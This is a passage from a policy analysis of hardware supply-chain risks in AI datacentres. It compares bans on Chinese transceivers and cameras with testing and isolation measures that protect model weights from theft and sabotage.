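| Accelerators | A few designers, most of them dependent on TSMC | Theft or sabotage of the model | Isolate the cluster and cap outgoing data |
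| BMC firmware | Several companies, plus the free OpenBMC, though most of the chips come from ASPEED | Control of every server | Use firmware the developer can build itself, on a separate network |
| Optical transceivers | Two Chinese companies make about 60 per cent of Nvidia's 800-gigabit modules | Shutdown | Encrypt the links and split the order |
| Cameras | Many companies | Help for a burglar or spy | Buy another brand and keep it off the cluster's network |

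Choosing a different supplier would help least with accelerators. Switching to AMD would protect the developer against a secret order to Nvidia or a flaw in Nvidia's firmware, but not against trouble at TSMC, which makes both companies' chips. The developer would also have to adapt its software. Running part of the work on a second design might still be worthwhile, so that one bad update could not stop everything.

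The developer can test whether the chips' security features work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest checking that the rest of the server can't read the accelerator's memory, that its attestation reports are valid and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A design fault would show up in the first chip tested. If only one chip in a hundred were faulty, the developer would need to test 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Testing that many is practical because the tests don't destroy the chips. However, the tests would not reveal a hidden circuit.

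Buyers can't fix some weaknesses themselves. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that makers of commercial accelerators don't promise protection against physical attack. Fixes for such weaknesses have to be in the design before it goes to the factory, so a developer ordering chips now can influence only a later generation, and a small customer may have no influence.

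The remaining safeguard is isolation, which works better for an AI cluster than for a phone network. A thief has to get the weights out of the building, and IAPS notes that they can take up terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to move unnoticed. If the developer capped the cluster's outgoing connection at one megabit a second, copying one terabyte would take about three months. A thief could compress the weights, probably with some loss of quality, but copying them would still take weeks. A datacentre that serves the public needs far more capacity, so the cap suits training better than a commercial service.

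A cap on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage, since a malicious accelerator could spoil a training run without sending anything out. Developers already face accidental errors of this kind, because some defective chips pass factory tests and then produce wrong answers without reporting an error. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Google screens its hardware and builds in redundancy to catch these chips. The same checks should catch crude sabotage. But if every chip in a batch had the same malicious change, repeating a calculation on another chip from that batch would give the same wrong answer. The developer would have to repeat some of the work on another maker's chips, and even without sabotage the results would differ slightly because of rounding.

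The developer has the most control over the BMC firmware, because it can order servers that support OpenBMC and build the firmware itself. If it has to take a server maker's own firmware, it can ask for an outside review and put a deadline for security fixes in the contract. The critical MegaRAC flaw showed why a deadline matters, because each server maker had to adapt AMI's fix before owners could install it.

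It should also put the BMCs on a network with no route to the internet and block them from contacting one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that an intruder who takes over the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. IAPS thinks a thief could also take the weights out through the management network, so the cap on outgoing data has to apply there too.

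Transceivers are the hardest purchase to get right because the choice of suppliers is poor, even though good safeguards exist. Encryption deals with most of the risk of theft. To guard against a shutdown, the developer can use modules from different makers on parallel routes, so that the network would slow down but keep running if one maker's modules all failed. If the developer's order matched the average supplier mix for Nvidia's 800-gigabit modules, Innolight and Eoptolink would supply about 11,000 of the 18,500.

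One buyer could probably cut that share by ordering early from companies such as Coherent, but the whole industry could not do so at once. Liu (2026), in *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers*, reports that American restrictions would create an opening for other companies, but orders alone don't add manufacturing capacity. The developer might reasonably accept some Chinese modules now, as long as it keeps spares from another maker and records where each module is. If a technician took five minutes to swap a module, ten technicians could replace all 11,000 in a little over two weeks.

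Refusing Hikvision and Dahua cameras is easy by comparison, because a site needs few cameras, many companies sell them, and they don't affect the cluster's performance. But switching brands isn't enough. RAND describes how activists broke into cameras sold by the American company Verkada, 150,000 of them according to a press report it cites, and in some cases got into customers' internal networks. Cameras from any vendor should be on their own network and record locally.

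A regulator would also treat the four components of this cluster differently. It could ban suspect cameras at almost no cost, and a ban on Chinese transceivers might work with enough notice. For BMCs, rules on who writes, signs and reviews the firmware would do more good than a list of banned companies, because the known flaws were mostly in American products. A ban on accelerators that depend on Taiwanese factories would stop American AI development.

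### Where the comparison with telecoms fails

When Britain told its telecom operators to stop buying from Huawei, they could turn to Ericsson and Nokia. Most buyers of leading AI accelerators have no such alternative to TSMC, so banning it would mostly leave them without chips. This is the main reason the lessons from Huawei apply better to transceivers and cameras than to the most sensitive part of an AI datacentre, the chips that hold the model.

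Datacentres are easier to count and protect than phone networks. Microsoft is building 35 in the United States, while Union Telephone, one of the small carriers in the rip-and-replace programme, had 115 mast sites on government or tribal land alone. A datacentre has guards and locked doors, and its owner can enter without a customer's permission, whereas carriers needed permission to replace devices in people's homes. Datacentre owners are among the richest companies in the world, so suppliers listen to them more than to small rural carriers.

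AI companies also replace their computing equipment sooner than telecom operators do. If a government stopped new purchases from a distrusted supplier, routine replacement would remove most of that supplier's modules and chips within several years, without a removal order. But frequent replacement weakens the case for inspection, because each generation of chips has new circuits and firmware. The NCSC could not apply what it learned from one Huawei product to the next, and accelerators change faster than base stations. Power and cooling equipment can outlast several generations of accelerators, so a mistake there lasts about as long as a mistake on a phone mast.

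The biggest difference from telecom may be how much one compromised site matters. A hacked base station affects one neighbourhood, but a single datacentre can hold a copy of a company's best model. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth even more to a rival government. A developer can spread a training run over several sites, as Microsoft has begun to do, but then it has to protect the long-distance links between them, which Guo and Tomlinson count as a separate threat.

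Isolating a cluster from outside networks is practical, but isolating parts of it from each other slows the work down. Security teams usually divide a network into sections and inspect the traffic between them, so that an intruder in one section can't easily reach the rest. This works much less well for the accelerators in a training run because they exchange so much data so fast, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

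Ordinary breakdowns make the comparison harder still. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI datacentres fails every day and sometimes every hour. An attacker could hide a lot of sabotage among those failures. But developers have had to design training runs that save their progress and continue without the broken machines, so a limited shutdown would disrupt training less than it would disrupt a phone network.

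### Broad bans, or testing and isolation

Supporters of broad bans can say that a ban needs no inspectors and no proof of a backdoor. It also deals with updates that nobody has written yet, which no test can do, and it reaches companies that would otherwise do too little about security. IAPS argues that private firms will underinvest in security because they don't bear the harm that a theft does to their competitors and their country. It recommends discouraging Chinese components through the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology, which were also the basis for the datacentre rules that the Trump administration shelved.

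The cost of a ban depends on how broad it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, expects the big American cloud companies to pay for a transceiver ban. Warnings that it would halt datacentre building are probably exaggerated, but other parts of the supply chain also have shortages. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* warns that difficulty buying electrical equipment can hold back the power projects that AI datacentres need. A ban on foreign power equipment might make that equipment even harder to buy while doing little to protect model weights.

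Testing and isolation are useful because they work whoever the attacker is. A capped connection stops a thief whether they altered a Chinese module, hacked an American switch or bribed a contractor. It also protects developers that buy accelerators, since all of them have to rely on a supplier they worry about.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes isolated buildings for running finished models, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technology. But such a site would have little connection to the outside, software that rarely changes and very few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials, not for ordinary business. Training is harder to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to carry large data transfers between their most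 protected areas on encrypted physical media, and they admit that this might make training across several sites impossible. A company that accepted this requirement alone would fall behind its rivals, which is a good argument for a government standard that binds them all.

Delay makes both approaches harder. Each datacentre that opens with Chinese transceivers adds to the number someone may later have to replace, though this matters more for long-lived equipment than for modules that will be obsolete in a few years. For isolation and testing, construction and chip design set the deadlines, because a developer can't easily add shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues' task force therefore wants AI companies to prepare now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level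 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, also calls for a fast effort.

Governments can use different approaches for different hardware. Isolation should come first for accelerators, since nothing else is available, and quick bans make sense for cameras. For transceivers, the 2027 chip ban is a better model than the sudden listing of routers. Vendors say that American production would take two to three years to set up if they rushed, and a ban with a fixed start date about that far ahead would give them a reason to start. Datacentre owners might use the notice to stockpile Chinese modules, as the FCC feared importers would do with old cameras, but faster modules arrive so often that a large stockpile would soon be out of date.
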